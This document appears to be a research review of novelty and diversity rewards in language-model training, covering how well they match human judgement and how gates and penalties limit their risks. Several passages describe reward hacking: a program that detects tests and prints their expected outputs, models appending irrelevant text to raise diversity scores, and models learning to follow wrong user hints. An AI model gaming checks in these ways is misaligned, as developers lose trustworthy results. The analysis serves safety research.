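A surprisal bonus would compete with precision more directly, since it can reward the false claim itself. In an answer with 20 claims, replacing a true claim with a false one lowers the precision term by about 0.05. Suppose the false claim is 20 times less probable under the reference model, which makes it 3 nats more surprising. Ignoring the other terms, the policy would favour the false version once λ exceeded β by about 0.016. With 50 claims, a margin of 0.007 would be enough, because a single false claim lowers precision less in a longer answer while its surprisal bonus stays the same.

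### When the right answer is "I don't know"

A truthful model should decline questions that have no answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested how training that rewards only correct answers affects this behaviour. They used another model, o3-mini, to make competition problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary condition.

One problem asked which number had been erased from a run of consecutive positive integers, given the average of the rest. The original version stated where the run began, but this one did not. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

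The cause lies in the reward. A wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score 0, while a guess has some chance of scoring 1, so guessing is always at least as good. Shi and colleagues changed this by making 10% of the training problems unanswerable and giving 1 point for declining those. The table shows how often four models declined unanswerable questions after each kind of training:

| Model | Mathematics, ordinary training | Mathematics, 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, ordinary training | Factual questions, 10% unanswerable |
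|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 16% | 35% |

The three larger models learned to decline unanswerable problems, and they did the same with factual questions, although all the training problems were mathematical. The smallest model barely changed on mathematics. In most cases, accuracy on answerable problems fell by five percentage points or less, though it fell by ten on a set of only 40 competition problems.

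Shi and colleagues did not reward novelty, but a novelty term could easily make the problem worse. Li, Galley and colleagues set out to suppress "I don't know" in their early chatbots, but it is the right reply when a question has no answer. A diversity reward has a similar bias. If all eight responses in a DARLING group admit ignorance, they all mean the same thing and each earns zero. If one of them invents an answer instead, it earns full marks for diversity, and only a low quality score would keep it from being rewarded.

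### Unsafe answers are often unusual ones

Refusals of dangerous requests are also very similar to one another. Successful safety training makes compliance rare, so a harmful answer has high surprisal under the reference model. A bonus for surprisal therefore works against the safety training.

Suppose the reference model complies with a dangerous request 0.1% of the time, β is 0.1 and the reward model scores refusals 0.2 higher. If we treat refusal and compliance as single responses, the optimal policy complies about 0.014% of the time without a novelty term and 0.43% of the time with a novelty weight of 0.05, about 30 times as often. A stronger penalty for compliance would lower both rates, but the novelty bonus would still multiply the odds of compliance by the same factor.

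The data used for creativity training could also make a model less safe. Ismayilzada and colleagues trained their CrPO models on creativity ratings. If raters found a harmful idea more creative than a harmless one, even ordinary DPO on the same data would train a model to favour the harmful idea. The paper's main automatic evaluation covered novelty, diversity, surprise, quality and creativity, but not safety.

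Ismayilzada and colleagues also trained a plain DPO model on the same pairs, so comparing it with the CrPO models can show whether unsafe answers come from the data or the novelty weighting. The data would be the likelier cause if the DPO model gave as many unsafe answers as the CrPO models, and the novelty weighting would be if the CrPO models gave more. The comparison should include ordinary prompts as well as dangerous ones, since a model trained to be surprising might produce harmful content in response to an innocent request.

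### How a reward spreads traits it does not measure

A reward can make a trait more common without measuring it, as long as the trait tends to occur in responses that score well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which the evolutionary theorist George Price published in 1970. For any trait that one can judge from the text alone, the change in its average level during a training step is

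ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where s is the amount of the trait in a response and ω is the response's probability after the step divided by its probability before. If training favours responses that have the trait, for whatever reason, the covariance is positive and the trait spreads.

Suppose 80% of a model's stories are conventional and 20% are unusual, and gratuitous cruelty appears in 5% of the conventional stories and 20% of the unusual ones. Overall, 8% of the stories contain it. If one round of training on a novelty reward raises the share of unusual stories to 30%, the overall rate rises to 9.5%, even though the reward doesn't measure cruelty and the rate within each kind of story stays the same.

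Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a model with half a billion parameters, which they trained to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint that someone had suggested a particular answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In different runs, the hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. They then gave the trained models 512 questions with wrong hints and changed each hint to see whether the answer changed too.

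Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. The effect was close to zero in the runs with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, and in a run without hints. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time carries no information, so following it brings no extra reward. The developers' reward was accurate throughout, yet some models learned from it to defer to the user's suggestion. User ratings may have similarly favoured agreeable answers before OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

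The sum of the estimated covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. Some agreement is expected, because the Price equation is an algebraic identity that holds for any training step. Soubki and colleagues explain that it accounts for past changes and does not forecast later ones. In practice, developers can use it to see which covariance to watch.

For a surprisal bonus, the covariance rule for average reward extends to any such trait. Under the optimal policy,

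rate of change of a trait's average level with λ = (1/β) × covariance of the trait and surprisal.

Before adding a novelty bonus, a developer could therefore sample responses from a policy trained without it, score them for false claims or unsafe content, and check whether the more surprising responses score worse. If they do, a small novelty weight will initially increase the false or unsafe content. This check can't predict the effect of a large weight, because the covariance between surprise and such content changes as the policy does.

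The DARLING-trained model's false claims about a random number generator could be a case of this. The responses that mentioned a generator may simply have been the ones with less common numbers. A count over many prompts could establish whether that is so, since one prompt is not enough.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Its developers have verified it on several training pipelines. They aim to find out which pressures favour misaligned traits, so that model developers can act on the cause. A novelty term in the reward would be another pressure to measure.

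### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks (reward hacking) may also misbehave elsewhere. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) write in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that reward hacking could generalise to behaviours such as deception, cyberattacks, help with forbidden activities and sabotage of research. For sabotage, they cite Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues). Soubki and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that reward hacking can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour develops broader kinds it was not trained on.

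The study is only indirect evidence about novelty rewards. Its result would apply only if a model exploited the novelty reward and that kind of exploit generalised to other tasks. The known exploits of novelty measures, such as the two-word poem and the mathematics solutions that switch languages, look more like degenerate writing than deliberate cheating. It is not known whether learning them would make a model deceptive in other tasks.

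More plausibly, a novelty reward could help a model discover ways to cheat. Suppose eight programs pass a set of automatic tests. Seven solve the problem the same way, and the eighth detects the tests and prints the expected outputs. Under ordinary GRPO, all eight score 1, so training does not favour any of them. Under DARLING's formula, each genuine solution differs from only one other program and scores 1/7, while the program that prints the expected outputs differs from all seven others and scores 1.

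The advantage shrinks as cheating spreads. Once four of the eight programs cheat in the same way, every program earns 4/7 and the diversity reward no longer favours either kind. By then the model cheats half the time on a problem it could already solve honestly. Ordinary GRPO would also reinforce the cheating program if the honest attempts failed the tests, so the diversity reward adds the most risk on problems where the model was already succeeding.

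## Whether the measures capture novelty that people value

A diversity reward can favour a story or a research idea for being different, even if readers would not find it original. Higher novelty scores therefore matter only if they match what people consider original. Several groups have compared the usual scores with human judgements, mostly of fiction.

### Four scores for two sentences

Suppose a model has already written "The old man kept the lighthouse" and can follow it with one of two alternatives. Sentence A is "An elderly fellow tended the beacon." Sentence B is "The old man sold the lighthouse." Most readers would call A a paraphrase and B a new event, but the common measures disagree:

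| Measure | What it measures | Which sentence scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram count | Word sequences that the earlier text lacks | A, with five new word pairs out of five, against two out of five for B |
| Surprisal | Improbability under a language model | Probably A, because its words are less common |
| Embedding distance | Distance between numerical representations of meaning | Unclear, since both are probably close to the original |
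| Learned equivalence classifier | Whether people would call two texts different | B, if the classifier works as intended |

The classifier comes closest to the reader's view, but it gives no indication of whether selling the lighthouse improves the story.

### What expert readers call creative

In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), Saakyan, Kim and colleagues asked 26 professional writers to judge short expressions in 100 passages of fiction. Half the passages came from the *New Yorker* and half from two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2. An expression counted as creative if the writer found it novel, meaningful on its own and appropriate in context. An expression's n-gram score was high if its words rarely followed one another in the models' training data, which contained trillions of tokens.

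A writer found a human author's expression "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" creative, although its n-gram novelty was 1.5 standard deviations below average. In a smaller follow-up with newer models, GPT-5 produced "said the morning blessings in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which scored 2.4 standard deviations above average but did not make sense in context to the expert readers. A reward for rare word sequences would favour GPT-5's expression over the human author's.

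About 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty did not count as creative. That share is high partly because the writers rated only about 7% of all the preselected expressions as novel. The odds that an expression was creative nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in n-gram novelty, but a quarter of the creative expressions scored below average.

The models also handled rare phrasing worse than people did, which is a more serious problem for training. In OLMo-2's text, each standard deviation increase in n-gram novelty was associated with 38% lower odds that an expression suited its context. In the human text, novelty made no difference. Saakyan and colleagues studied finished passages and did not train a model on the score, but rewarding a model for rare phrasing would push it towards the kind of text it writes badly.

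For whole stories, the scores were almost unrelated to readers' opinions. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and 100 from five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People rated each story for creativity and ten related qualities. The Creativity Index, which measures how few of a text's phrases already appear on the web, had a rank correlation of 0.07 with rated creativity.

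Perplexity, the exponential of average surprisal per token, had weak negative correlations with almost all the ratings, so readers slightly preferred the more predictable stories. This raises doubts about whether CrPO's surprise score and CoVO's originality score, which are both based on surprisal, capture novelty that readers value. Two of the study's three authors, Franceschelli and Musolesi, developed CoVO.

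Readers disagree about stories, which limits how high any such correlation could be. The embedding score in this study also compared sentences within one story, whereas a diversity reward compares several responses to the same prompt. The study is therefore stronger evidence against rewarding surprisal than against rewarding diversity.

### Different wording, similar stories

Franceschelli and Musolesi read the NoveltyBench answers of models trained with CoVO and found that training had mainly changed the form of the sentences. The original models tended to follow one or two templates, while the trained models used several, often to name the same things. Some answers did have new content. But the benchmark's learned classifier counted twice as many distinct answers from the Llama model after training, so a classifier trained on human labels can also count rewordings as distinct answers.

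The mathematics results show the same pattern. On the MATH problems, CoVO raised a length-corrected count of distinct word sequences from 5.72 to 5.82, but an embedding-based measure of diversity stayed at 0.80. The solutions remained very similar, with changes only in parts of the working.

Measures of meaning can also give different results. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo models' stories grew closer together in embedding space after post-training, but still counted as distinct on a measure based on logical contradiction. Both results can be right, because two stories can share a subject, such as a lonely lighthouse keeper, and still contradict each other if one keeper dies and the other lives.

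All these scores miss some similarities in the overall shape of stories. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, found that emotional arcs and types of opening became less varied even when training used methods designed to preserve diversity. It tentatively suggests that preference data implicitly favours certain patterns, which training then amplifies.

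For example, a detective story, a romance, a western and a space opera could all open with the weather and move from grief to acceptance. Their vocabularies would differ, their embeddings would probably be far apart, and DivLM would reward the difference in genre. *Narrative Flattening* criticises earlier work for measuring repeated words and embedding distances without specifying which properties of a narrative are worth preserving. A developer could add emotional arcs to the reward, but the model might still converge on another pattern that nobody had thought to measure.

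### Model judges and fiction

Many researchers use another language model to judge quality, originality or both. Tutone and colleagues had a large open model rate their 200 stories without telling it who had written them. Human readers had rated the human and AI stories almost equally for originality, with averages of 3.13 and 3.18 out of 5. The model gave the human stories an average of 4.68 and every AI story a 5.

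The judge's creativity ratings also seemed to reflect different qualities from the readers'. The readers' ratings were closely linked to novelty, originality and surprise, while the judge's were linked most closely to how elaborate a story was. For the human-written stories, the judge's ratings of surprise had a rank correlation of 0.01 with the readers' ratings.

A judge like this would be a poor way to score quality in training. If it gave all eight stories in a DARLING group a 5, the diversity score alone would determine which ones training favoured.

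Not every model judge prefers AI writing. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a judge with a detailed scoring guide rated human film synopses above model-written ones, by 2.69 to 2.02. But it judged the same text consistently across three runs only 40% of the time. The bias towards AI writing can also be extreme outside fiction. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human drafts of literature reviews first, while a model judge gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness, compared with 2490 for GPT-5.2's drafts.

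Training on a model's judgements can produce plainly broken text. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short fiction. In their comparison runs, a judge scored each story against a fixed list of criteria. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. Some stories contained junk tokens, such as a string of stray symbols after the words "small-town oddities for".

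The junk came from this comparison method, not from the one Motwani and colleagues proposed, which uses a frozen copy of the original model to compare stories in pairs and introduces new criteria gradually. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of responses, and in 70.5% of comparisons they preferred the proposed method's output to the original model's. So training with a model judge can lead to improvements that people recognise, depending on how the judge is used.

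They also tried adding a novelty bonus for stories whose internal representations differed from those of the rest of the group. With a weight of 0.1, the win rate against the original model fell from 74% to 60% on one benchmark and from 69% to 49% on another. On a third benchmark, the score rose from 80.9 to 82.2. GPT-5.2 judged all three, so the bonus could appear to help or hurt depending on the test, even with the same judge. The first benchmark uses only 40 pairs of stories, so part of that drop may be chance.

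Human judges can be impressed by strange prose too. *LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is*, a 2026 essay, discusses a prize-winning story on the website of the literary magazine *Granta*. The judges had praised the story's "lyrical precision", but the essayist found it full of nonsensical metaphors and suspected that a model had written it. This suspicion was unproven, and the essayist acknowledges that people also write incoherent metaphors.

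### Research ideas after the experiments

With research ideas, people can test whether apparent novelty lasts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from either a human expert or an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper. Expert reviewers then scored the projects without knowing where the ideas came from. Other reviewers had already scored the written proposals:

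| Score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas lost their early lead on every measure. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. The remaining difference between the two groups was not significant in the analysis that counted each idea once, so the experiment does not establish that the human ideas were better.

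The researchers had changed only experimental details, such as datasets, so changes to the ideas explain little of the drop in scores. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that a method would work, while reviewers of the finished projects could see weak results, missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. This difference explains the lower effectiveness scores more readily than the lower novelty scores, though a method may also seem less original once its details are clear.

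All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so results might differ in other fields or with newer models. No one had trained the agent with a novelty reward, either. Still, the study gives reason for caution about rewards based on written proposals, such as the one Li, Jing and colleagues used for machine learning ideas. Such a reward would have favoured the AI ideas because of ratings that the experiments did not support.

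Model reviewers may be even less suited to assessing novelty. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews concentrate on technical validity and give less attention to novelty than expert reviews do. However, models can judge overall quality as well as people do. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts on 68% of comparisons between research reports, while experts agreed with each other on 58%, though the test covered only ten pairs.

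### Better classifiers and human readers

Supporters of novelty rewards can reply that these results mostly discredit crude measures, since learned classifiers compare meaning and human comparisons measure what people like. DARLING's mathematics results support the point about classifiers, because rewarding different solution strategies worked better than rewarding unusual word sequences.

But classifiers make mistakes. If one wrongly labelled 22% of same-meaning pairs as different, eight paraphrases of one idea would receive an average diversity score of 0.22 instead of zero, and training would favour the paraphrases most often mislabelled. That 22% matches the overall error rate of DARLING's classifier for everyday prompts. Even with a perfect classifier, the reward would need a separate judgement of each answer's quality.

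Models seem to be worse at judging whether an expression fits its context than at recognising novelty. Saakyan and colleagues asked several models to pick out the expressions that expert writers had marked. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of a model's choices that were right with the share of marked expressions it found. GPT-5 scored about 41 out of 100 for novel expressions and 14 for expressions that did not fit their context, against 10 and 2 for random choices. In separate comparisons, GPT-5's novelty ratings helped predict which passages experts preferred, but its ratings of contextual fit did not.

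Training a judge on human preferences may help. *LitBench* (2025) reports that judges' performance on human stories carried over to newly generated ones. But those stories did not come from a policy trained to exploit the judge, and Raychev and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy on human stories did not guarantee its reliability during training.

Human comparisons are the most direct evidence of what people value, and CrPO's models did well in them, but such comparisons are too expensive to use as the reward. Saakyan and colleagues paid their writers about $100 for every ten passages. At that rate, having an expert read eight responses to each of DARLING's 10,000 training prompts once would cost about $800,000. Human comparisons are more practical for testing a finished model, if readers see several responses to each prompt. When they see only one, a model can win by repeating the same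 good answer.

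## Whether gates, caps and penalties keep novelty rewards in check

A model can exploit a diversity reward even when its final answers are checked exactly. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on GSM8K, rewarding it with one point for a correct final answer plus a score for how much the responses in a set differed from one another. The model learned to solve the problem and then keep writing. When asked how many coins a girl had, it correctly answered 110, then wrote out an unrelated competition problem about a sum of powers of five and began to solve it.

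The extra text did not lower the correctness reward, which depended only on the final answer. It raised the diversity score because that score compared whole responses, and different irrelevant endings made the solutions look less alike.

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues tried multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the prompt and the response, so that only text related to the question would earn credit. The model then added superficially related text. After correctly working out that a man named Bobby spent five hours on lunches and breaks, it made up a problem about walking Bobby's dog and solved it.

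The failure disappeared when a reward model replaced the answer check, because the reward model scored the whole response and could penalize irrelevant text. The trained model nearly matched ordinary GRPO on single attempts at GSM8K (76.3% against 76.8%) and solved more problems within ten attempts (91.2% against 87.9%). But this replaces an exact check with a learned score, which a policy might also exploit. A developer could instead discard everything after the final answer before measuring diversity, though the model might then put the filler before the answer.

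### Bonuses for correct answers only

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, kept the answer check and restricted the bonus. Their method, DIVER, gives a wrong answer 0 and a correct one

1 + λ · min(d, σ),

where d measures how far a solution differs from the others in its group. One version of d compares wording. Another counts the share of a solution's formulas that no other solution contains. The cap σ is 0.65 and λ starts at 0.1, so the bonus never exceeds 0.065. The weight λ also falls during training, which encourages exploration early on and accuracy later.

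To test the first restriction, they gave the bonus to correct answers only, to wrong answers only, or to all answers. When wrong answers could earn it, responses became extremely long and test accuracy fell sharply. Adding a length penalty stopped the growth in length, but accuracy stayed poor because the model could still earn the bonus for unusual wrong answers.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus limited to correct answers averaged 43.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7% when trained with a version of GRPO already modified to encourage exploration. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, it averaged 58.8% with the bonus and 55.2% with the modified GRPO. These runs used no KL penalty, so the improvement did not depend on one.

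The cap limits the bonus's effect less than it seems to, because GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight solutions are correct, and four have a diversity of 0.3 while the other four have 0.6. Their rewards are 1.03 and 1.06, and their advantages are −1 and +1, as large as if half the solutions had been wrong. Cutting λ to a tenth leaves those advantages unchanged. The cap and the falling weight therefore matter mainly on problems where the model sometimes fails.

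Hu, Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof, based on the theorem about potential-based rewards, that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. However, their total bonus equals the diversity of the finished response, and this leftover term breaks the guarantee when the final potential is not zero. Restricting the bonus to correct answers would not have prevented the irrelevant ending in the coin problem either, since the answer was correct.

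### Keeping the diversity score within bounds

A cap can also be part of the diversity measure. For two responses with similarity s, the measure that Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues use is

log[(1 + γ)² − s²],

where γ is a constant they normally set to 1. If γ were 0, two identical responses would score minus infinity, and avoiding duplicates would outweigh any difference in quality. At γ = 1, two completely unrelated responses score only 0.29 more than two identical ones. At γ = 0.1 the gap is 1.75.

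Since they scaled quality rewards to a maximum of about 1, the smaller constant could let diversity outweigh quality. Their experiments with groups of four responses fit this explanation. On an instruction-following task, the average reward-model score was 6.56 at γ = 1, 6.72 at γ = 0.5 and 3.44 at γ = 0.1. The share of distinct four-word sequences at these settings was 0.69, 0.83 and 0.96.

With γ at 1, the novelty weight mattered much less. On GSM8K, raising the weight from 1 to 5 increased accuracy from 76.3% to 77.7% on single attempts and from 91.2% to 93.3% within ten attempts. On instruction following, raising it from 1 to 2 lowered the quality score from 5.92 to 5.42. A bounded bonus seems to make the weight easier to choose, but does not remove the trade-off on open-ended tasks.

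### More credit for rare solutions that work

Another approach scales the training signal instead of adding a bonus. In Uniqueness-Aware Reinforcement Learning, which Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Rewarding the Rare*, a larger language model sorts eight solutions to a problem by their overall strategy. The method then computes the ordinary GRPO advantage from correctness alone and divides it by

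f^α,

where f is the number of solutions that share the strategy and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect.

Suppose three solutions reach the right answer by algebra, one reaches it by geometry, and four others use algebra and fail. The ordinary advantages are +1 for correct solutions and −1 for wrong ones. With α = 1, the geometric solution still gets +1, each correct algebraic solution gets +1/7 and each wrong one gets −1/7. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign, so a wrong solution never gets a positive advantage for being unusual.

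Hu, Wang and colleagues averaged the success rate over every number of attempts from 1 to 64. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.131 before training, 0.116 after ordinary GRPO and 0.160 after their method. Gains were smaller in physics and very small in medical diagnosis, where the model scored 0.560 after GRPO and 0.564 after their method.

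They also checked whether the variety was real by comparing the model's correct solutions with methods people had published for 20 AIME problems. Within 32 attempts, the trained model found more of the human methods than the original model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five, while the original found two. They did not include the model trained with ordinary GRPO, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the uniqueness weighting.

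As a side effect, the method penalizes rare wrong answers more than common ones. A failed attempt gets the full −1 if no other attempt in the group used its strategy, while a common mistake gets only a fraction of that. Training may therefore discourage promising but unfinished ideas and be slow to correct common errors.

If every solution in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero, so rare solutions get no extra reward. The method therefore cannot add variety on problems the model always solves, but it also avoids the problem DARLING has when eight programs all pass their tests and one does so by cheating. If some honest programs fail, a lone cheating program that passes is again a rare success and gets the largest advantage.

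### A sum, a product and a gate

Fiction has no correct answer to check, so how a reward combines quality and diversity matters more. Suppose a model writes four ghost stories, and each gets a quality score and a diversity score from 0 to 1 (the scores here are invented). A sum reward adds the two scores. A gated reward adds the diversity score to the quality score only if quality is at least 0.6.

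| Story | Quality | Diversity | Sum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well written, familiar plot | 0.90 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.10 |
| Well written, unusual plot | 0.80 | 0.7 | 1.50 | 0.56 | 1.50 |
| Muddled, unusual plot | 0.40 | 0.9 | 1.30 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Gibberish | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Group average | | | 1.24 | 0.29 | 0.76 |

GRPO makes responses that score above their group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. All three rewards give the well-written, unusual story the highest score. The sum and the product also encourage the muddled story and discourage the well-written familiar one. Only the gate encourages both good stories and discourages both bad ones.

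The sum ranks the stories much worse as the novelty weight rises. At a weight of 3, the muddled story scores 3.10, the gibberish 3.05 and the best story 2.90. A weight on the product would multiply every reward by the same number, so the ranking would not change. The gated ranking also stays the same, because the two bad stories receive no diversity credit at any weight.

### A threshold for each prompt

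A fixed threshold would be too strict for some prompts and too lenient for others. *Forty Shades of Blue* therefore sets one for each prompt in its method, MoDA. Before training, a reward model scores five responses from the original model, and the threshold is

τ = lowest score + α (highest score − average score).

During training, a response scoring s receives a quality reward proportional to tanh((s − τ)/width), where τ is the threshold and the width depends on the gap between the original model's average and lowest scores. This reward is bounded, positive above the threshold and negative below it. Only responses at or above the threshold receive the diversity reward. Separate penalties apply to responses that are too long, switch language, or have formatting faults such as mentioning their assigned role.

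This gate can be fairly lenient. If the original model's scores range from 2 to 8 with an average of 5, and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3.5. A response can score noticeably below the original model's average and still earn full credit for diversity. Above the threshold, diversity may also outweigh quality, because MoDA gives diversity a weight of 100. A difference of 0.1 in diversity changes the reward by 10 points, while the quality reward has a fixed maximum.

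Even so, the gate made a large difference. The table gives average accuracy on seven general tests when the model answered normally and when it answered in one of its six numbered roles. Diversity is the average distance between responses to open-ended prompts:

| Reward | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, in a role | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, role prompts only | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
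| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Sum, diversity weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Sum, diversity weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Sum, diversity weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| MoDA, with gate | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

At a diversity weight of 100, the model trained with the gate kept its accuracy, while the model trained with the plain sum lost almost all of its accuracy in its roles. But the gated model had a modest advantage over the plain sum with a weight of 1. MoDA reached a diversity of 0.482 in the main experiments, perhaps because it trained for four passes over the data and the comparison models trained for two.

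The numbered roles also protected the model. Even versions that failed completely in a role stayed close to the original model's accuracy when they answered normally. A developer can therefore limit the damage by training for novelty under a special instruction and omitting it for factual questions.

*Forty Shades of Blue* also compares MoDA with DARLING, which multiplies quality by diversity. After training on the same prompts as MoDA, DARLING had a diversity of 0.203 and an average accuracy of 57.9%, below the original model's 62.9%. With DARLING's own training prompts, its accuracy was 62.7%. The comparison favours the gate, but the two methods also differ in their diversity measures, penalties and use of roles.

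### The KL penalty and early stopping

The KL penalty applies to all movement away from the reference model, whatever the reward. In CoVO, which has no gate, it largely prevented useless responses such as the two-word poem. DIVER worked without a KL penalty, and Hu, Wang and colleagues used a coefficient of only 0.001, so the penalty may matter less when wrong answers cannot earn a novelty bonus. GX-Chen and colleagues found that the penalised objective itself often favours a single type of answer, so the penalty is also a poor way to protect variety.

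A strong penalty can suppress useful changes along with harmful ones. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured this in supervised training on another model's outputs, not in preference training. Without a penalty, 29.6% of the model's responses were misaligned and task accuracy was 99.9%. The strongest KL penalty cut misaligned responses to 3.6% but also lowered accuracy to 87.6%. A penalty only on drift in the direction associated with the unwanted trait cut misaligned responses to about 6.5% with no loss of accuracy, though results varied considerably between runs.

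Unlike the targeted penalty, a KL penalty doesn't require a developer to know which trait to watch for, so it is a reasonable backstop against failures nobody has anticipated.

Early stopping had much the same effect as a KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments with ordinary rewards. It could also help with novelty rewards, because a policy may find good unusual answers before it finds nonsense. But a developer has to know when to stop, and accuracy would not have shown this in the coin problem, because the model kept answering correctly. The right stopping point can also depend on the novelty weight. After two passes over the data in *Forty Shades of Blue*, the models trained on plain sums with weights of 10 and 100 had collapsed in their numbered roles, while the model trained with a weight of 1 was still more accurate than the original.

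### Several reward models instead of one

A developer can also combine several reward models, so that a policy gains less from exploiting a flaw in any one of them. A cautious version uses the lowest of their scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because their members can share the same errors. If all the reward models learned from preference data that favours long answers, for instance, combining them will not remove that bias.

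Cautious scoring can also work against novelty. Suppose three reward models each give a familiar story 0.8 and give an unusual one 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. If only the lowest score counts, the familiar story wins by 0.8 to 0.5, although the averages are close (0.8 and 0.73). Reward models are likely to disagree most about text unlike their training data, so an ensemble scored this way may reject good unusual stories along with bad ones. Averaging the scores would penalize unusual stories less, but it would also give less protection against a response that one model badly overrates.

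### A proof about language drift

Penalties for strange language may also limit performance. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied models that write out their reasoning and receive a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They define language drift as the average KL divergence of the model's reasoning and answers from those that people would write.

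They proved that such training permits unlimited drift, because the reward does not depend on the reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning limits drift by tying the model to a fixed set of examples. They also proved that for any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher expected reward, so a model held to a fixed limit cannot reach the best possible score.

The reason is that the highest-scoring policy always gives the most likely correct answer, while people sometimes give other answers. If people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, a model that is right 99% of the time has a drift of at least 0.14 nats. The minimum rises to 0.37 nats at 99.9% accuracy and 0.60 at 99.99%. Each tenfold cut in errors adds about 0.23 nats, so perfect accuracy would mean infinite drift.

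With a limit of 0.60 nats, the model in this example loses only one correct answer in 10,000 and doesn't have to write any strange sentences. The theorem proves that there is a loss, not that it is large, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that in practice a little drift may be enough for some tasks. They argue that the conflict is more serious on problems people usually get wrong, because a model that reasons like a person would usually get them wrong too.

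In their experiments, drift appeared mainly when models learned tasks the original model could not do. They also cite DeepSeek's finding that a penalty for mixing languages made a model's reasoning easier to read but the model less accurate. Readability matters for safety because developers inspect a model's reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

The proof does not include a novelty reward. But if the correctness reward does not depend on how the model reasons, even a small bonus for unusual text could strongly influence its reasoning. The irrelevant endings that Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues found are an example of a model changing its text in a way that the correctness reward does not penalize.

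### When the quality score is wrong

The main objection to gates is that they are only as good as the quality score they rely on. The results for GLM-4-9B, a second model in *Forty Shades of Blue*, support this objection. The reward model gave long answers higher scores, and the trained GLM model learned to open with phrases such as "As a model...". MoDA's length penalty starts only after 512 tokens, so it does not penalise a short answer with a needless introduction.

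Removing these introductions raised GLM's quality score on NoveltyBench from about 2.7 to 3.3. This recovered only about 40% of the loss, so the gate must have let through other faults too.

The gate also failed to stop some models from switching language, so MoDA needs a separate penalty for it. For GLM, that penalty had to be at least 100 times as strong as for the other models. Each penalty targets a known exploit, and a policy may learn others.

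Setting the threshold from the original model's scores does not correct these errors. If the reward model overrates long answers, a policy can clear the threshold more easily by learning to write longer answers than the original model did.

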